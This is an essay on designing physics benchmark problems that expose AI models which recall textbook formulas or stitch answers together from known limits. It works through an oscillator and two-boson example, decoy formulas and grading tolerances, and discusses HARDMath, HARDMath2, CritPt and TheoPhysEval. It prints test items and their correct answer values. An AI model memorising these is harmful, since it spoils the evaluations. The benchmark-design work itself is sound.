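5. Grade there, with a tolerance smaller than the smallest gap between a decoy and the exact answer.

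### The position spread of an oscillator

Take a particle of mass m on a spring, vibrating at angular frequency ω. Even at absolute zero, quantum theory doesn't let it sit still at the centre. Its mean square distance from the centre is then ħ/2mω, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. With j quanta of energy, the mean square distance is 2j + 1 times as large. At temperature T the average number of quanta is n = 1/(e^(2u) − 1), where u = ħω/2kT, so in units of the zero-temperature value the spread is

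1 + 2n = (e^(2u) + 1)/(e^(2u) − 1) = coth(u).

The spread is 1 when the particle is cold (large u) and 1/u, the classical value, when it is hot (small u).

The easiest decoy is the sum, 1 + 1/u. It counts the quantum part twice, because 1/u is already the total spread of a hot particle. The sum is still plausible because quantum jitter and thermal motion look like independent causes, and variances from independent causes add. Two other decoys are Churchill-Usagi blends, which add the squares or cubes of the limits and then take the corresponding root.

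| u | Correct | 1 + 1/u | √(1 + 1/u²) | ∛(1 + 1/u³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.03 | 11.00 (+9.6%) | 10.05 (+0.2%) | 10.00 (−0.3%) |
| 0.5 | 2.164 | 3.000 (+39%) | 2.236 (+3.3%) | 2.080 (−3.9%) |
| 0.75 | 1.574 | 2.333 (+48%) | 1.667 (+5.9%) | 1.499 (−4.8%) |
| 1 | 1.313 | 2.000 (+52%) | 1.414 (+7.7%) | 1.260 (−4.0%) |
| 1.43 | 1.122 | 1.699 (+52%) | 1.220 (+8.8%) | 1.103 (−1.6%) |
| 2 | 1.037 | 1.500 (+45%) | 1.118 (+7.8%) | 1.040 (+0.3%) |
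| 10 | 1.000 | 1.100 (+10%) | 1.005 (+0.5%) | 1.000 (+0.03%) |

The square root is never more than 8.8 percent off, so a grader with a tolerance of 10 percent would accept it at every temperature. With a tolerance of 5 percent at u = 1, the grader would reject the square root but still accept the cube root, whose error never exceeds 4.8 percent.

The best single test point is where the smallest error among the decoys is largest. For these three decoys, that is near u = 0.75, where all are off by at least 4.8 percent. A tolerance of 1 percent there rejects all three and leaves plenty of room for rounding. Testing only at u = 1.43, where the square root is worst, would be a mistake because the cube root is nearly right there and crosses the correct curve at about u = 1.87.

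### Changing the system so that recall fails

Textbooks on quantum statistics contain coth(u), so a model can get this problem right without deriving anything. To prevent this, the writer needs to change the problem in a way that alters the answer between the limits but keeps its leading terms at the limits, for example by forbidding the oscillator to hold exactly two quanta.

Putting two identical bosons in the same well has the same effect. Bosons are particles, such as helium-4 atoms, that can share a quantum level. The problem is to find the mean square distance of a particle from the centre when the two bosons exert no force on each other.

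Because the particles are identical, a state is fixed by how many quanta each of them holds, without saying which particle holds which number. Call the smaller number a and the larger a + d. The total is 2a + d, and a and d can each be any whole number from zero upwards, independently of each other. The probability of a state is proportional to e^(−2u(2a + d)), so the average of d is 1/(e^(2u) − 1) and the average of a is 1/(e^(4u) − 1). Each particle holds half of the total on average, which gives a spread of

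1 + 1/(e^(2u) − 1) + 2/(e^(4u) − 1) = coth(u) − ½[1 − tanh(u)].

In the cold limit the subtracted term goes to zero. In the hot limit it approaches 1/2, which is negligible beside 1/u. Both leading terms are therefore the same as for one particle. Physically, two cold bosons both sit in the lowest level, and two hot ones are spread over so many levels that they rarely share one. Between the limits, bosons share low levels more often than distinguishable particles would, so they stay closer to the centre.

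The textbook formula, coth(u), is most wrong at about u = 0.55, where it gives 1.998 instead of 1.748, which is 14 percent too high. The error grows with the number of bosons. The formula is 27 percent too high for three bosons, where the correct value is 1.575, and 45 percent too high for five, where it is 1.373. The leading terms remain 1 and 1/u for any fixed number of bosons.

A matched problem with fermions can show whether the limits matter. Two identical fermions can't share a level, so the larger number of quanta must exceed the smaller by at least one. This adds one quantum to the total and exactly 1 to the spread at every temperature. The derivation is just as hard, but the spread in the cold limit is now 2, so checking that limit would show that coth(u) is wrong. As with the control that forbids one quantum instead of two, a model that gives coth(u) mainly for bosons is probably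 keeping the familiar formula because its limits are right.

### Scoring which decoy a model chose

A grader can record more than right or wrong. At u = 0.55 the two-boson problem separates the likely answers well:

| Formula | Value at u = 0.55 | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| coth(u) − ½[1 − tanh(u)] | 1.748 | Correct derivation |
| ∛(1 + 1/u³) | 1.914 | Blend of the limits |
| coth(u) | 1.998 | Recalled from the one-particle problem |
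| √(1 + 1/u²) | 2.075 | Blend of the limits |
| 1 + 1/u | 2.818 | Sum of the limits |

A tolerance of 1 percent distinguishes all of these values from one another. Counting the answers that match a decoy would therefore help to distinguish models that recall a complete formula from models that build one out of its limits, which a simple error rate can't do. Some matches would be accidental. If wrong answers were spread evenly between 1 and 3, about 9 percent of them would fall within 1 percent of one of the four decoys. Requiring a match at a second value of u would remove most of the accidental matches.

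The grader also needs problems where a limit applies, like the inside versions in Ran and colleagues' atmospheric-physics experiment. At u = 0.005 and u = 200, all four decoys are within 1 percent of the correct value. If a model also fails on these problems, an ordinary limit check would catch its mistake.

The problem should ask for a formula or a function, not for a number at u = 0.55, because a model that can run code could get the number by adding up the levels without writing a formula. Keeping the test points private also prevents a model from fitting its formula to them.

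### Benchmarks that grade each regime separately

Some existing benchmarks already contain parts of this design. In 2024 Fan, Martinson and colleagues (2024), in *HARDMATH*, generated 1,466 problems in applied mathematics that call for approximate formulas. GPT-4, one of the leading models at the time, solved 43.8 percent of a smaller test set. One problem asks for the integral of

1/(ε + 2x⁶ + 2x⁹ + 5x¹¹ + 5x¹³)

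from x = 0 to 56, with separate formulas for small, large and very large ε. The worked solution treats the integrand as a block of height 1/ε. Its width is the value of x at which the largest power in the polynomial becomes equal to ε. For small ε this power is 2x⁶, which gives 0.891/ε^0.833. A solver who knows the behaviour in each regime gets full marks, and nobody has to say what happens between the regimes.

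Fan and colleagues kept a problem only if its formulas came within 10 percent of a numerical solution at chosen points in each regime. By that standard, √(1 + 1/u²) would count as a valid solution for the oscillator at every temperature.

The choice of test point also matters in this example, because the printed solution contains a mistake. For large ε the largest power is 5x¹³, so the width is (ε/5)^(1/13) and the integral is about 0.884/ε^0.923. The printed solution takes a sixth root instead of a thirteenth and gets 0.765/ε^0.833. At ε = 2 the printed formula is 3 percent too high and the corrected formula is 12 percent too high, so a check with a 10 percent tolerance would accept the wrong formula and reject the corrected one. At ε = 1,000,000, well inside its intended range, the printed formula is about three times too large.

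### Test values between one and two

The successor benchmark, *HARDMath2* (Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), contains 211 problems from a Harvard graduate course. Students wrote many of them to be too hard for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each student also had to check the solution numerically, and a classmate reviewed it. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, solved 60.1 percent of the problems.

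The grader gives every variable a random value between one and two and compares the model's formula with the student's. For a dimensionless parameter, this range is often close to the crossover, so the comparison can show that an interpolation formula is wrong. But one random point isn't always enough. If a grader drew u from this range for the oscillator and allowed a 1 percent error, it would accept the cube-root formula about 43 percent of the time.

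Many of these problems also ask for an approximation that holds only when a parameter ε is small, and the grader still sets ε between one and two. One of them is the equation

εy″ − xy′ + x³y = 0

with y fixed at x = 0 and x = 1. If both fixed values are 1, the students' solution is

y = e^(x³/3) − 0.396e^(−(1 − x)/ε).

Replacing 1 − x in the last exponent by (1 − x²)/2 gives another valid approximation. At ε = 0.01 the two approximations never differ by more than about 0.1 percent. At ε = 1.5 and x = 0.5 they differ by 3 percent, so a strict grader would mark one of them wrong. Comparing two formulas at the random values can show whether they are the same function, but not whether either is accurate for the values of ε in the question.

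### Terms that vanish on the solution

One way the students made problems harder was to disguise a standard equation. For example, they added a drift to the Fisher-KPP equation, which describes how a population spreads as a wave. Adding a drift is the same as watching the wave from a moving vehicle. The drift they chose exactly cancels the motion of the standard right-facing wave, so the wave stands still. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead picked a speed of −1.83 because this made one term in its equation disappear. A disguise like this tests whether a model recognises a known problem, whose textbook answer is still correct once the model translates it to the moving frame.

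Another method was to add a complicated term that is zero for the correct solution. The falling beach ball gives a simple version. Its equation is dv/dt = 1 − v, and its speed is v = 1 − e^(−t). Now change the equation to

dv/dt = 1 − v + v(v − 1 + e^(−t)).

The new term is always zero if v = 1 − e^(−t), so adding it doesn't change the ball's speed. When one of the students' equations included a term like this, models often guessed a new form for the solution and got it wrong, although they could often solve the equation without the term.

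The students changed the equation without changing the answer, so a model that ignored the extra term and recalled the standard solution would be right. In the two-boson problem, making the particles identical changes the answer but not its leading terms. Only this second kind of change can reveal a limit-matching error, because a model that recalls the standard solution will pass every limit check and still be wrong in between.

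### Answers that are hard to guess

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark designed to make answers hard to guess. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 unpublished research challenges, spending over 40 hours on each. Because elegant results often come out as 0, 1/2 or π, the physicists chose systems and quantities with less predictable answers, such as a decimal number with several digits or a long expression. If an answer has too many equivalent forms, the model returns a function, and the grader runs it on test cases the physicists selected.

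The published sample challenge shows how this can also defeat a decoy. In it, a quantum computer stores two qubits (units of quantum information) in four physical qubits to detect errors. The task is to find the fidelity of the stored state, which is 1 for a perfect state, when each two-qubit operation fails with probability p. The answer is 1 minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials.

A physicist can check it in two cases. For small p the fidelity is close to 1 − 0.64p². At p = 15/16 every operation leaves its two qubits completely random, so the stored state is one of four possibilities at random and the fidelity must be 1/4. The decoy

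1 − 0.64p²(1 + 16p/45)

passes both checks. At p = 0.7 it gives 0.608, while the correct value is 0.317. The grader compares the two expressions algebraically, so it would reject the decoy. But if the question had asked for a number at p = 0.001, a more realistic error rate, the decoy would have been right to eight decimal places. An answer with many digits can be hard to guess and still follow from the leading term alone.

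Test values can hide an error even when they aren't limits. In another CritPt challenge, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol left out the complex phase of certain parameters in all four attempts, so its answer lacked contributions that can change the sign of the predicted coupling. A grader that tried only real values for those parameters would miss the error.

### Low scores and wrong answer keys

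In 2025, GPT-5 had the best score on CritPt, with 5.7 percent without tools and 12.6 percent when it could run code and search the web. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* with 35.7 percent. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 percent and that GPT-6 Astra did no better.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. Sous is one of the physicists behind the audit by Ansari and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.6 Sol 56 of the 70 test challenges with their original wording. It scored 82.6 percent against reference solutions the auditors derived themselves, with a language model judging whether the answers were equivalent. The auditors let GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, while Artificial Analysis did not run it in an agent setup, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the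 gap to differences in evaluation.

The benchmark's creators have since released a revised version. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 70 problems in it, 40 of which form a harder subset.

A wrong answer key can make correct answers look like limit-matching errors, so the writer should calculate the test values in a second way. For the two bosons, a program can add up the allowed pairs of levels without using the formula.

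Even careful experts make such mistakes. Thirty-five researchers contributed to TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading expert about a day. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90 percent. When the researchers showed the model their own solutions, it pointed out subtle errors in some of them. After they corrected these, its score rose to 49 out of 50.

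### Stating the accuracy and preventing leaks

The problem has to state how accurate the answer should be. If it asks for "an approximate formula" for the oscillator's spread, √(1 + 1/u²) is a reasonable reply, and marking it wrong would show only that the solver misunderstood how much accuracy was wanted. The students in Roggeveen and colleagues' course had this problem early on, when they asked for an expansion without saying how many terms they wanted. It is better to ask for an exact formula that holds at every temperature, or for a function accurate to 0.1 percent.

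The problem also needs to define the quantity precisely. "Spread" could mean the mean square distance or its square root, which are 1.748 and 1.322 for two bosons at u = 0.55. A grader can also demand too much accuracy. By default, Zhu and colleagues require 12 significant digits for exact numerical results, so an answer rounded to 1.748 would fail.

Once a problem and its solution are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then answer correctly from memory. Zhu and colleagues keep the solutions to their 70 test challenges private. Their grading server accepts only complete sets of answers, at most ten times a day, and returns only the overall score, which makes it hard to find the solutions by trial and error.

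Unpublished problems reduce the risk but don't remove it. On TheoPhysEval, switching off internet access hardly changed the models' accuracy. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that models may have absorbed so much of the literature that they can reproduce the formulas they need without searching. The study can't fully rule out that training data affected the results.

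Families of altered systems offer some protection against leaked answers. If the answer for two bosons leaks, the writer can ask about five, but this doesn't help if the general formula leaks too.

Writing problems that the best models get wrong at all is now the harder task. According to unwire.hk, Suvrat Raju, the physicist who started TheoPhysEval, said he won't produce another set because the contributors have already supplied the hardest problems they could. The two-boson problem is far easier than those, so strong models would probably solve it. A writer can make it harder by adding a force between the bosons. There may then be no closed formula, but the procedure needs only an exact value at each test point, which a computer can find by exact diagonalization, as Pozsgay and Vona did for short spin chains.
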